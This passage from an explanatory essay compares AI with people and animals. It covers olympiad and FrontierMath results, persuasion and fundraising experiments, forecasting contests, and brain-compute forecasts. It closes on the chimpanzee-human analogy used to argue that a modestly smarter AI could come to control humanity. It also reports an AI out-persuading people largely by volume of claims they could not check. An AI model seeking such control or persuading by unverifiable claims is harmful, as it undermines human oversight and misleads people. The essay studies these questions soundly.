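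In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Genewein and colleagues note that many of them come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). A successful check shows that the theorem follows as written, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and decide whether the result is interesting.

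Other claims are less settled. Genewein and colleagues refer to "candidate refutations" of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how much computing time certain problems need. Science 2.0 mentions, without vouching for it, a claim in November 2026 that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

In the natural sciences, no proof can replace an experiment. Google's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses, and laboratories later confirmed selected predictions from some of them. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) therefore treats Zahavy's limit as still open to debate. These selected confirmations don't establish a success rate, which depends on how many hypotheses the system produced and who chose the ones to test.

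How much these results count depends on the standard. By Amodei's definition, powerful AI can prove unsolved theorems, and some of the results seem to do that. Hassabis wants AI to come up with the conjecture, so even a flawless proof that settles a question Erdős asked would not satisfy him.

### Achievement and ability

Both standards judge ability by achievement, which also depends on other people and on luck. Einstein needed a kind of geometry he didn't know, and his friend, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, pointed him to it in 1912. In 1911 Einstein had predicted only half the correct bending of starlight. German astronomers travelled to Crimea to measure it during the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out and the Russian authorities interned them. Einstein had corrected his figure by the time British astronomers measured the effect in 1919.

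Several people often make the same discovery independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. General relativity is a partial example. The mathematician David Hilbert heard Einstein lecture on the unfinished theory in the summer of 1915 and was working on the same equations that November. Hilbert might never have begun without Einstein's ideas, but the last step probably didn't require Einstein.

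Such cases don't show that anybody could have made the discovery. Suppose that ten scientists are equally capable of it and each has a 20 per cent chance of making it in a given decade. On average, two will succeed and eight who are just as able will not. A prize is therefore good evidence that the winner was able, but we can infer little about the ability of scientists who didn't win one.

Amodei uses the history of biology to argue that skill matters more than chance. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives much of the field's progress, and says that the same few researchers often make several. Chance alone would rarely produce this pattern. If 10,000 researchers were equally likely to make each of 30 discoveries, the chance that anyone made more than one would be only about 4 per cent. But a first success also brings money, students and better equipment, so repeated success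 reflects more than skill. Amodei also notes that many discoveries came years late because other scientists didn't support promising work.

Someone who forecasts new medicines may not need to separate these causes, because they care about results, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to measure capacity. Achievement is also a better measure for machines than for people. Nobody can rerun Einstein's career from 1911, but a developer can restart the same system many times with the same papers and budget, and count how often it succeeds. The count would still reflect the system's tools and data as well as its ability. A system that does well in mathematics, where it can check its proofs in minutes, could do much worse in biology, where each check may take months.

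## Contests between AI systems and top human performers

Organisers can compare an AI with living people, rather than past geniuses, by giving both the same exam or having both try to persuade the same strangers. They have held such contests in mathematics, persuasion and forecasting, and AI systems have won several. What a win means depends on who took part, what rules each side followed and how the result was checked.

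### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. Each country sends a team of six, and each contestant works on six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42, and a correct answer needs a proof to earn full marks. About 8 per cent of contestants win gold, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025).

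| Year | System | Result | Who marked the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 4 of 6 problems | Two mathematicians |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35 of 42 points | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | Experimental model (OpenAI) | 35 of 42 points | Three former medallists |
| 2026 | Celia (Huawei) | 42 of 42 points | IMO organisers, according to press reports |
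| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 (RedNote) | 42 of 42 points | IMO organisers, according to the company |
| 2026 | Four models tested by an investor | 42 of 42 points each | AI agents |

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* announced the 2024 result, which is hard to compare with a student's. People first translated the problems into the proof language Lean. According to Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), the systems then solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others.

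Gemini Deep Think worked on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems in their original wording and within the students' time limit. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google AI Cracks Gold at Maths Olympiad with Gemini Deep Think* reports that the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed its score. OpenAI, which had not formally entered, asked three former medallists to check its model's proofs, according to Pakistan Today's *Google and OpenAI AI models reach gold level scores at math olympiad*.

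Some people disputed that any of this grading was official. The forum post *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to judge proofs on the spot. Coordinators, who mark the scripts, normally follow a confidential marking scheme and settle each mark in discussion with colleagues and team leaders. The blog post *IMO 2025* (2025) calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best" and argues that someone outside the companies should set the rules. In a statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Demis Hassabis said that IMO coordinators and experts had graded and certified Google DeepMind's results.

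Both companies published their proofs, and forum readers who worked through some of these found them complete. A correct and complete proof should earn seven points under almost any procedure, so the dispute probably has little effect on the two scores. Selective reporting is a more serious problem, because the IMO publishes every student's marks, while a company whose model does badly can withhold the result.

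At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in Shanghai, seven of the 666 students achieved a perfect score of 42. Huawei and the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) announced that their models had also scored 42, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and had to submit answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu says that nobody intervened during the test and that its answers went to the IMO's organisers for grading. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that Xiaohongshu's model was the lightest of the three in its family.

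The investor Deedy Das then reported that four more models had scored 42 in his own tests. Jurnalul's Romanian article *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that AI agents based on Anthropic's model Claude marked those answers. One of the four models was also Anthropic's, so it and its marker may have shared blind spots.

A model with a perfect score matches the top 1 per cent of contestants, who are among the best in their countries. But contestants must be under 20 and must not have started university, so the reference group contains no professional mathematicians. Because 42 is the maximum score, two models that both reach it could differ greatly in ability.

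### Teams of mathematicians on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that range from undergraduate work to questions that challenge winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes it, held a competition in 2025 to measure how well people do on it. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that about forty people took part, all either strong undergraduates or specialists with advanced training. They formed eight teams of four or five, and each team had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but they couldn't use generative AI or ask outsiders for help.

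The average team solved 19 per cent of the problems, and most teams solved between 13 and 26 per cent. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, then the best model on FrontierMath, beat the average team by solving five problems, or 22 per cent. But the teams combined solved eight, or 35 per cent, counting every problem that at least one team solved.

The average human score understates expert ability because no team had specialists in all four advanced fields that the problems covered. The combined score overstates it because it gives people up to eight attempts at a problem and counts only the successful ones. It describes an imaginary team that always knows which member is right, much like the composite of the best humans in some definitions of superintelligence. Epoch AI concludes that a fair human score for the competition is between 20 and 30 per cent, which puts the model roughly level with people.

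Together, the eight teams solved only 35 per cent of the problems, because they mostly solved the same ones. If each team had had an independent 19 per cent chance of solving each problem, they would together have solved about 81 per cent. All five problems that the model solved were among the eight that the teams solved.

The competition had a larger share of research-level problems than the full benchmark, so Epoch AI also recalculated the scores to match the benchmark's mix of difficulty.

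| Basis | Average team | All teams combined | o4-mini-medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 23 competition problems | 19% | 35% | 22% |
| The same results, reweighted | about 30% | 52% | about 37% |
| The full benchmark | Not tested | Not tested | 19% |

In both comparisons where people and the model faced the same problems, the model scores between the two human levels. But it loses even to the average team if one compares its actual score of 19 per cent on the full benchmark with the reweighted human scores. Epoch AI makes this comparison, putting the human level at 30 to 50 per cent and concluding that AI was not yet superhuman. It also doubts its own adjustment, because the same method predicts 37 per cent for the model, almost twice its real score. This may be because the easier competition problems were unusually easy for their level.

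Later models have far surpassed o4-mini-medium, but the human level is still hard to define. "Expert level" could reasonably mean the score of an individual mathematician, a team of five, or a team with a specialist in every field. The individual would probably have scored lower than the team of five, and the team of specialists would have scored higher.

### Debate champions and fundraisers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured persuasion by how much people's opinions changed. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either a person or an AI, without knowing which. They then rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group, who had chatted with an AI about a non-political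 topic.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
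| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had strong incentives to perform well. They chose the topics, earned £30 an hour plus a bonus for each conversation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. After the coaching, they made about 50% more factual claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated persuasive effect as large as the AI's.

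The AI won largely because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. The number of checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of checkable claims closely tracked the size of the effect. The number of accurate claims tracked the effect less closely, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

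The AI's advantage therefore looks more like Bostrom's speed superintelligence than his quality superintelligence. The slowed version is the relevant test of whether AI argues better than a champion, word for word, and it only drew. For concerns about AI in political text messaging, the unrestricted version is more relevant because campaigns would not slow the AI down.

In a further experiment, which measured behaviour, eighteen canvassers from a British fundraising company competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to get participants to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The company had collected £824,297 for the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group's, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

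When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. All the conversations were in writing and between strangers, so a canvasser on a doorstep or a politician whom voters already trust might do better.

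Hackenburg and colleagues registered their experiments before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. They have published the data but not most of the transcripts, partly because others could use the transcripts to train more persuasive systems.

### Forecasting against experts

In forecasting contests, people and machines state the probability of future events. Organisers usually score them with the Brier score,

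(f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Somebody who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25.

AI forecasters are usually compared with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. Studies usually pool the forecasts of several superforecasters, so "superforecaster level" means the level of an expert group. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes ForecastBench, a test that compared language models with experts and the general public on 200 questions in summer 2024.

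| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters, pooled | 0.096 |
| General public, median forecast | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 0.133 |

The best model matched the public's median forecast, which is much more accurate than a typical member's forecast. Taking the median cancels out many individual errors, so a model could be less accurate than a crowd's median and still outperform almost everyone in the crowd. The median is available before anyone knows the outcome, whereas the teams' combined score on FrontierMath requires someone to pick out the correct answers.

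ForecastBench includes only questions about events that haven't happened yet. Many earlier studies included questions about events that had already happened, and some researchers who announced near-superforecaster performance in 2024 made serious mistakes. A few asked about events that occurred before the model's training ended, so the answers could have been in its training data. Others let the model search the web and find articles written after the event. Some also used too few questions to support their conclusions.

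The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests in which a combination of the best AI systems competes with about ten expert forecasters on roughly 100 questions. Lee and colleagues report that models have improved steadily from one generation to the next. In 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, another of the site's tournaments.

Winning one tournament is weaker evidence than it seems, because luck has a large effect. Suppose that every event in a tournament has an 80 per cent chance of happening, and that one forecaster always answers 80 while a slightly worse one always answers 70. The worse forecaster gets the better score almost one time in five over 50 questions, and about one time in thirty over 200. A lucky winner is also more likely when a tournament has many entrants. Repeated high finishes by the same system would be better evidence that it forecasts as well as the experts.

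### Conditions that change the result

In all these contests, small changes to the rules could have changed the winner. In the FrontierMath competition, o4-mini-medium took 5 to 20 minutes per problem. A team of five had less than an hour of combined working time per problem, while participants who answered a survey spent about 40 minutes on their favourite one. Epoch AI thinks people would have gained a lot from extra time, because related work on machine learning tasks suggests that humans keep improving after AI systems have stopped.

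The tools allowed in a contest can favour either the AI or the humans. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to prevent the use of AI-generated text, and their human persuaders couldn't start typing until the other person had replied. Both rules kept the comparison controlled but may have slowed the human persuaders, and speed mattered most.

Scores also depend on the number of attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13 per cent of the benchmark's hardest problems in each of two runs, but 17 per cent when counting problems solved in either. A single run can also contain many attempts, as when OpenAI's model for the 2025 olympiad explored many lines of reasoning at once. OpenAI did not disclose what this cost. Cline, which makes programming tools, reports that its gold-level result in 2026 cost 12 cents, though it ran the test itself.

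The hints people give an AI system can be easy to overlook. After the 2025 olympiad, other people got the ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve five of the six problems, but they had added hints such as a suggestion to use induction, a standard method of proof. Knowing which method to use can be much of the work. According to Luong and Lockhart, Google DeepMind also added general hints and tips on how to approach IMO problems to Gemini Deep Think's instructions, though these reveal less than a hint about a particular problem.

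The choice of human competitors can affect a contest's result as much as any rule. Replacing random online workers with elite debaters cut the same AI's lead by almost half. In the FrontierMath competition, most participants came from the Boston area, where few mathematicians specialise in analysis, the branch of mathematics that grew out of calculus.

### Standards for the human side

A human baseline is the human score that researchers compare with an AI's score. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues that found common weaknesses in these baselines. Many come from small samples or from people who were easy to recruit. People and models often answer different sets of questions, and researchers often don't report how uncertain the scores are.

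The FrontierMath competition shows how large this uncertainty can be. If one treats the 23 problems as a random sample, the model's five correct answers are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 10 to 42 per cent. That range includes the average team's score and the combined score of all the teams. Epoch AI accordingly described the model's 22 per cent and the average team's 19 per cent as roughly equal, but a journalist could easily have reported that AI had beaten the mathematicians.

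*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a proposed reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities. Under the standard, developers who include a human baseline should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and any differences between the human and AI tests. Developers without a human baseline should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the standard with reports on three leading models from spring 2025. All three developers gave some of the recommended details, but many were reported inconsistently and a few were missing from all the reports.

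Contest organisers can also set standards. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) created a separate track for AI models at its 2026 contest, and a jury verifies the entries. Under the rules (IOAI, 2026), a model that the public can't use may receive a percentile but no award, and only the organisers may state how models compare with the human contestants. Similar rules at the 2025 IMO would have prevented much of the argument over who had graded which results.

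### From one contest to wider ability

A fair win is good evidence that a system can do the task under similar conditions. A charity that wants to raise small donations by text chat can learn a lot from the experiment with canvassers. It can learn much less about whether the same AI could manage volunteers, although a person that good at fundraising might well be considered for that job.

People draw such wider conclusions about each other because human abilities tend to go together. In the United States, for example, students who do well in AIME, a contest with short numerical answers, can qualify for the USAMO, which requires proofs. For AI models in early 2025, success in AIME did not carry over to the USAMO. The forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI's o3-mini excelled at AIME, where the main idea is usually obvious to anyone who has seen enough similar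 problems. But no model did well at first on the USAMO held that March, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO*.

The gap closed four months later, when two models solved five of the six IMO problems. Epoch AI had argued in March that the available models had much of what they needed for proofs and that minor improvements might be enough. A good score in one contest can therefore indicate what the next models will do, even when it is weak evidence of what the current model can do elsewhere.

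Unlike chess programs, general-purpose language models have now done well at olympiad proofs, political persuasion, fundraising and forecasting. Each contest may be narrow, but a system that could do only a few things would be unlikely to keep winning at new ones. If contests were a random sample of intellectual tasks, a system that could win at only half of all tasks would have a 6 per cent chance of winning four in a row, and about a one in a billion chance of winning thirty.

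In ForecastBench, Lee and colleagues report that models that forecast better also tend to rank higher in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer, and to have used more computing power in training. This suggests that abilities go together to some extent in language models, as they do in people. But a model could improve at every task and still be far above people at one and far below them at another.

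The wins also belong to different systems. Huawei's Celia has a perfect olympiad score, and Claude raised the donations, but nobody has entered one fixed model in all four kinds of contest under comparable rules. The contests are not a random sample of intellectual tasks. Organisers choose tasks that can be set in writing, finished within hours and scored easily, all of which suits language models. Thirty such wins would be strong evidence that a system can do most short written tasks, but much weaker evidence that it can run a laboratory for a year, which no contest in the sample resembles.

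## Ranking machines against animals by brain size and computing power

Animals can't take the tests used to compare AI with people, such as olympiads, so some researchers compare machines with animals by their hardware. They estimate how much computation an animal's brain performs and when a computer of that power will be affordable, and they expect machines to match the animal at about that time.

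### Moravec's chart

The roboticist Hans Moravec produced the best-known version. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he starts with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that do some of the same work. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and it does so about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina takes

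1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the whole brain to 100 million MIPS. Moravec predicted that home computers would reach this before 2030.

Moravec's chart plots animals and machines by computing power and memory, with each division on the axes marking a thousandfold increase. According to the caption in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, each position shows the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic that animal's or machine's behaviour. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) uses the same scale to predict what robots would be able to do.

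| Brain | MIPS | What a robot with this power could do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housefly | 100 | Follow a road | 1990s |
| Guppy | 1,000 | Map a room in three dimensions | 2000 |
| Lizard | 5,000 | Do simple chores, if programmed for each situation | About 2010 |
| Mouse | 100,000 | Learn from reward and punishment | No date |
| Monkey | 5 million | Rehearse actions in a simulated world | No date |
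| Human | 100 million | Reason abstractly and generalise | Before 2030 |

The chart ranks brains by the computing power needed to imitate them, not by ability. Deep Blue's chips examined 200 million chess positions a second, and an ordinary computer would need about 3 million MIPS (million instructions per second) to do the same. That puts the machine between a mouse and a monkey, although neither animal can play chess. The chart puts people at 100 million MIPS, but Moravec estimates that they do arithmetic at less than a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction a second.

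Moravec also checked his estimate against Deep Blue, which matched Garry Kasparov with a thirtieth of the computing power Moravec attributed to a brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured that fraction. If Moravec's estimate for the brain had been ten times higher, one three-hundredth might have seemed plausible too.

The step from the retina to the whole brain is also uncertain. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec's first estimate, in the 1970s, was one trillion operations a second. In the 1980s he scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion. He later scaled up by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 100 trillion. His predicted dates also changed. In 1974 he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a powerful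 enough machine in about ten years.

### Carlsmith's range for the human brain

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of answering this question. He measured computing power in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that a computer performs each second. He relied most on estimates of the computing power needed to simulate the brain's signals in enough detail to reproduce its performance.

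This method counts the operations needed to simulate the signals that cross synapses (the connections between neurons) and to work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith assumed that each synapse passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second and that each signal takes 1 to 100 operations to simulate. With Moravec's figure of 100 trillion synapses, that comes to between 10^13 and 10^16 FLOP/s. Working out when neurons fire, at 100 to a million operations a second for each of 100 billion neurons, adds between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

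Carlsmith considers 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s a plausible range for the computing power needed to match the human brain. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second, is within the range, but it is based on the retina. Carlsmith gives less weight to such estimates because the retina may differ too much from the rest of the brain.

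In 2020 a chip that cost about $10,000 could perform 10^14 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), and Japan's Fugaku supercomputer could perform about 4 × 10^17. Neither was as capable as a person. Besides speed, a computer needs enough memory and the right software. Developers of modern AI produce that software by training, which takes far more computation than running the finished system. One image classifier in Carlsmith's report uses about 10^10 operations to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train.

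### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", and then when a developer could afford that much. She pictured transformative AI as able to do almost everything that remote workers do. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* lists the six "biological anchors" behind the computation estimate. Three of the anchors are versions of one method.

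| Anchor | Basis for the cost of training | Cotra's median for 2020 (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a human brain computes from birth to age 32 | About 10^28 |
| Neural network (three versions) | A model with the brain's processing power, and as much data as a model of that size needs | About 10^31 for the cheapest version |
| Genome | The same processing power, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | About 3 × 10^33 |
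| Evolution | What all animals' nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | About 10^41 |

The three neural-network versions differ in how long a task must run before the developer can tell whether a change to the model helped. This could take seconds or years, and training on longer tasks takes more computation.

The estimate in the first row depends heavily on adjustments. Thirty-two years at 10^15 FLOP/s is about 10^24 operations, a ten-thousandth of Cotra's median. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, so developers were already close to the unadjusted figure.

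Cotra gave 90 per cent of the weight to the anchors and the rest to the possibility that all of them were far too low. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050. In her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she moved it to about 2040, mostly for reasons unrelated to brains. By then she thought that an AI able to automate most AI research would count as transformative, and that it might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do.

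Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) traces most of the remaining error to Cotra's estimate of how quickly algorithms would improve, getting more out of the same computation. Cotra expected an improvement of about 30 per cent a year, based mainly on one study of image recognition, but the actual figure was about 200 per cent. Combined with growth in computing power itself, this multiplied effective computing power by 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6. With the measured growth rates, a later version of the model puts AGI at 2030.

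Such a date depends surprisingly little on the estimate of the brain. If the target were a trillion times the effective computation behind a 2020 model, developers would reach it in about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and in about 12 years at 10.7-fold. A target a thousand times higher would take only three more years at the faster rate. A forecaster could therefore get the date roughly right with a badly wrong estimate of the brain, so a correct date would be weak evidence that brains are a good guide.

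Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the method from the start because he didn't trust the anchors and expected researchers to find new techniques that would make the calculation irrelevant. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) agrees with him and points out that over 90 per cent of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, tiny worms. How much individual nematodes compute has no obvious bearing on how humans evolved, and averaging a meaningless figure with better ones doesn't fix it.

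Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting limits. The evolution anchor works better as an upper limit than as part of an average, since 10^41 operations might be enough even if most of them were wasted. But even then, the figure leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment in which the animals evolved.

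### Bees and image classifiers

Cotra's method assumes that brains and AI systems get roughly similar results from similar amounts of computation. She cited image classifiers, which seemed about as good as bees at visual tasks. Eleni Shor, an Open Philanthropy intern, checked this claim in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning*, posted under the name guicost.

Shor looked for a task that both bees and machines had attempted, and chose learning to classify pictures from very few examples. In a 2004 experiment, bees flew into a maze, saw a sample picture and then chose between four others, one of which led to sugar water. During training, the correct picture was identical to the sample. In the final test, it only showed the same kind of thing, such as a landscape or a plant stem, and the bees chose correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance.

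Shor compared the bees with a 2019 image classifier that sees one labelled example of each of five kinds and then classifies new pictures, which it did correctly 73 per cent of the time. Shor estimated that the bees would be right about 55 per cent of the time with five options, but thought their pictures were harder to tell apart, partly because two of the four kinds were similar flowers. The bees also saw their pictures from a distance, at an effective resolution of about 20 by 20 pixels, compared with 32 by 32 for the classifier's.

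A bee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses. Shor assumed that they work like human ones and used Carlsmith's figures, which give about 13 billion FLOP/s for the whole brain. About a third of the brain handles vision and learning, and Shor guessed that a bee takes five seconds to choose.

| | Bee | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with five options | About 55% (estimated) | 73% |
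| Operations per picture | About 20 billion | About 20 million |

The bee therefore used about 1,000 times as much computation. Shor concluded that this broadly supports Cotra's approach, because estimates of brain computation are uncertain by a factor of about 100 and a much larger gap would have been more damaging. The test is lenient, because the approach could also have survived the result Shor had expected, which was that the bees would be more efficient.

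The comparison also favours the machine in several ways. Its designers built it for this one task, while a bee uses the same brain to fly, navigate and find flowers. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, guessed that a transformative AI, which would also need broad abilities, might need only 20 times less computation than a human brain, not 1,000 times less. Shor also counted only the computation used to classify a picture, not the computation used to learn how, and bees need far fewer examples than machines do. Putting the thousandfold gap into Cotra's model moves her median forecast from 2050 to 2035, but Shor recommended moving it only to 2045.

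### Synapses and parameters

A simpler way to compare machines with animals is to count connections. A synapse has a strength that changes as an animal learns, much as a neural network's parameters change during training. If one parameter is equivalent to one synapse, a language model can be ranked against animals by comparing its parameter count with their synapse counts.

Moravec gives no synapse count for the mouse, but his other figures imply 100 billion. He rates a mouse at 100,000 MIPS and allows a megabyte of memory for each MIPS and a byte for each synapse.

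| | Synapses or parameters |
|---|---|
| Honeybee | 1 billion |
| talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931 | 13 billion |
| Mouse | About 100 billion (implied) |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Human | 100 trillion |

GPT-3 ranks just above the mouse by number of connections, with about one for every 570 in a human brain. It is less than 0.2 per cent of the way from bee to human on a linear scale, but about 45 per cent of the way on a logarithmic one.

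It isn't clear which parameters to count, because many newer models use only some of them for each word. A model with a trillion parameters that used 50 billion at a time would rank above the mouse if all its parameters were counted, but below it if only those in use were counted.

GPT-3's rank just above the mouse describes its abilities poorly. It can write a passable essay, but it can't cross an unfamiliar room and remember the way back, as a mouse can, because it takes in only text and has no body. A newer model connected to a camera and wheels could try, but might still get stuck where a mouse would not. Moravec attributes this kind of gap to evolution, since our ancestors competed at perception and navigation for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people began doing long calculations only recently and the brain is poorly suited to them.

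### Are these the right things to count?

A parameter may do much less than a synapse, or sometimes more. A reader of Shor's post cited a study in which researchers needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a single neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. If that much detail matters, matching a brain would take far more parameters than it has synapses. But another reader noted that many parameters end up near zero, and engineers can often ignore these with only a small loss of accuracy. The amount of training matters too, since a smaller model trained for longer can match a larger one.

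It is also unclear whether training resembles a lifetime of learning or the whole of evolution. One participant in the discussion of Cotra's update argued that evolution belongs in the count because brains are not blank at birth. Another replied that the genome is far too small to contain what an adult brain has learned. By Moravec's figures, a few billion bits of genome could specify only about a hundred-thousandth of the information in 100 trillion synapses. But a short genome could still include good rules for learning, which evolution spent a long time finding. The lifetime count omits that search, while the evolution count includes even the worms that contributed nothing to it. Cotra's medians for the two counts differ by a factor of about 10 trillion.

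Brain size is also an unreliable guide to ability across species. Bees can learn to recognise particular human faces and to tell Monet's paintings from Picasso's, with a hundred-thousandth of our neurons. Moravec notes that the largest dinosaurs had several billion neurons, while the small mammals around them had at most several hundred million. Correcting for body size, as the encephalization quotient does, changes the order but doesn't establish which order is right.

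Estimates of a brain's computing power depend on the method. Moravec equates a neuron with about 1,000 instructions a second, so a bee's million neurons come to 1,000 MIPS, the same as a guppy on his scale. Shor's estimate of 13 billion FLOP/s for a bee would place it above the lizard on Moravec's scale.

### Hardware dates and the order of abilities

Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach 10^14 operations a second by about 2030, and a $10,000 chip had already reached that speed in 2020. He and Cotra were also right that AI would improve as developers got more computing power. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the progress since 2020 to enormous data centres.

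But Moravec misjudged who would pay for that power. In 1998 he doubted that anyone would devote a $20 million supercomputer to creating one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. In an exchange with Moravec that year, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether, if computing power determined the pace of AI research, the field would advance faster by giving a few researchers supercomputers and laying off the rest. AI companies have since concentrated their computing power in much this way, though without laying off everyone else. They have done so partly because, as Moravec noted, training is expensive but the developer can copy the trained system to any number of machines.

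The animal scale was less accurate as a forecast of abilities. Home computers passed the lizard's 5,000 MIPS well before 2010, but the predicted robot that could do almost any simple chore did not appear. Moravec had expected robots to acquire perception and movement first and abstract reasoning last, roughly as animals did. Language models instead learned to write essays and prove theorems without first learning physical tasks such as cleaning a kitchen.

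Another picture in the 1998 paper is more accurate. It shows human abilities as a landscape that computers gradually flood, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. It correctly places mathematics below movement. But it places social interaction too high, at least for interaction in writing, since an AI has already out-argued debate champions and raised more for charity than professional fundraisers.

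## The gap between chimpanzees and humans as a model for superhuman AI

Many writers on AI risk draw a lesson from comparing humans with chimpanzees, although brain size is a poor guide to ability across species. The two species' ancestors separated about six million years ago. Human brains are now three to four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but they have the same main parts. Despite this similarity, humans control what happens to chimpanzees, whose survival in the wild depends on whether people protect or clear their forests.

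The argument is that a modest difference between two minds can lead to an enormous difference in what they can do. A machine modestly more intelligent than humans might then have as much control over us as we have over chimpanzees. And because the difference between chimpanzees and humans arose quickly by evolutionary standards, engineers might produce the next one quickly too. The conclusions about power and speed need different evidence.

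### Yudkowsky on speed

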